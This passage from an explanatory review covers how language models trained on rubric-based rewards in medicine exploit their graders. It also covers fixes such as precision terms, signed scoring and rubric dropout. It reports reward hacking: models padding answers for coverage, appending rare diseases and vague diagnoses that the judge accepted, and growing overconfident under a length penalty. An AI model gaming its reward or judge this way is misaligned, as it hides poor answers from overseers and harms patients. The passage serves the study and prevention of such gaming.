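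Ryu and colleagues had less success with extra criteria. They added two, requiring every part of an answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct. They also tried a different reward that combines coverage with precision, the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. If P is precision and C is coverage, the simplest version is

F = 2PC / (P + C).

An answer with a coverage of 0.9 and a precision of 0.1 has an average of 0.5 but an F of only 0.18, so extra coverage can't compensate for padding. The table shows the results on medical questions. The last column shows how often GPT-5.4, judging without a rubric, preferred the trained model to the original.

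| Training reward | Coverage | Precision | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | n/a |
| Coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% |
| Coverage, two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% |
| Coverage, new criteria added during training | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% |
| Judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% |
| Coverage and precision combined | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% |

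A difference in weight may explain why adding one criterion helped in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* while adding two barely helped here. The criterion that helped carried between a sixth and a third of the total weight, while an ordinary criterion in a long rubric carries a few percent. The two teams also measured success differently. The high figures in the last two rows are partly due to the rewards, which both favoured the correctness and brevity that GPT-5.4 then assessed. Still, including precision reduces coverage only slightly.

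Zhu and colleagues changed the score for each criterion instead. An ordinary judge gives 0 whether an answer omits the correct dose or states a wrong one. Theirs gives +1 for correct content, 0 for missing content and −1 for wrong content. This raised the score on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult part of the test, from 32.7 to 36.4 in a single training run. Averaging can still hide an error, because two correct items and one error average 1/3, the same as one correct item and two omissions.

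### Where the comparison with classifiers holds

Many easy points can outweigh an important failure in a rubric's weighted sum, much as the average hid the classifier's failures on patients without chest drains. A missing criterion is a deeper problem than a missing subgroup label, because even an answer with a perfect rubric score could be bad. It is more like the flaw in the hospital software that predicted costs instead of illness.

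A rubric's sum also lets strengths offset failures within one answer, whereas a classifier's average offsets failures on some patients with successes on others. The patient who overlooks the referral is the same one who received the pages of general advice. A doctor could notice this by reading a single answer, but would learn very little about a classifier from one missed collapsed lung.

Held-out criteria serve the same purpose as a subgroup audit, since both score a model on a distinction that was left out of its training score. They cover only what someone thought to include. Deciding whether advice is appropriate also takes more judgement than a radiologist needs to see whether an X-ray shows a drain, and in these studies language models made the decisions.

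*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared its main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with physicians on earlier answers. The judge's agreement with individual physicians was 0.62, close to the physicians' average of 0.65. Without a rubric, though, judges could disagree sharply. On science questions, leaving out ties, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the original model to the one trained on the weighted sum in 1% of comparisons, while GPT-5.6-luna did so in 90%. The two judges also disagreed about whether ProRubric's medical answers were better than the original model's. However, both preferred the original model's medical answers to those of the model trained on the weighted sum, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 66% of comparisons and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%, again leaving out ties. The evidence that the weighted sum harmed medical answers is therefore fairly strong, but clinicians would need to read the answers to establish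 how much.

Unlike most of the classifier studies, these studies follow a single model through training. In a repeat of the medical experiment, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and ended at 23.8. Stopping at step 200 would have prevented the failure in the model trained under Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge, but in this repeat even the first checkpoint was too late. If appropriateness fairly measures the intended objective, this is reward hacking in the full sense.

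A language model that learns from its own answers can also find new loopholes. Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, rewarded a model when its list of possible diagnoses included the right one. Models appended rare diseases to every case and gave diagnoses so vague that the judge accepted them. The team then added a penalty for diagnoses that also matched most of the similar but incorrect ones listed in the original case reports, which the judge treated as too vague.

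### Audits that go out of date during training

A classifier stays the same after an audit unless someone retrains it, but reinforcement learning keeps changing a language model's answers, so a test that was accurate at the start can become misleading.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of criteria when grading the original model's answers, but by the end of training the panel rejected most of the new credits it gave. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a second judge from the same family as the one used in training. On the original model's answers, the second judge passed 27.5% of all the physicians' criteria while DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed them. That share was 44–46% on the trained model's answers, so training had moved the answers towards the kind on which the two judges disagreed.

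A fixed rubric makes this easier because any shortcut that satisfies a criterion earns points at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore left out a random selection of criteria each time. Without dropout, the score from the training judge on HealthBench-Hard rose to 72%, while the score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell. Dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1%. The gain was larger on science questions, from 50.4% to 57.4%, but scores still declined after their peak. Random omission makes shortcuts less reliable, but it doesn't add anything missing from the rubric.

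Fixing one fault can also create another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small general-purpose model with a penalty for long answers. At the strongest setting, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words), but the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have thought the penalty worked. The team uses the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where correcting one bias in the reward shifts optimisation to another.

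They prove that an audit of a fixed collection of answers can't rule this out, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer. The reason is that the outcome of training depends partly on the model's starting habits. In the standard theory, training changes the probability of each answer y according to

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(R(y) / β),

where β sets how closely the model must stay to its starting point. Suppose that three kinds of answer earn the same reward until a length penalty takes 2 points off the long ones. With β = 1, two invented models change as follows:

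| Kind of answer | True quality | Model X, before and after | Model Y, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and careful | 0.7 | 80% → 35% | 80% → 35% |
| Short and careful | 0.8 | 18% → 58% | 2% → 6% |
| Short and overconfident | 0.3 | 2% → 6% | 18% → 58% |

The average quality of X's answers rises from 0.71 to 0.73, while the average for Y's answers falls from 0.63 to 0.47. An auditor who scores the same stored answers with the same rewards gets identical results for both models. To see the difference, the auditor must examine answers each model writes after training with the penalty.

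Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on removing biases from rewards and found that none reported enough to show that a bias had been removed rather than shifted to another feature. Twelve found improvements in the optimised model's answers, but did not report on enough other features to rule out such a shift. The team recommends training at least two different starting models on the corrected reward, then measuring accuracy, length, confidence and flattery in their new answers. Even if these checks found no bias, they would cover only those four features. A developer of a medical model would also need to check features such as where an emergency referral appears in the answer, and repeat the checks after each further round of training.
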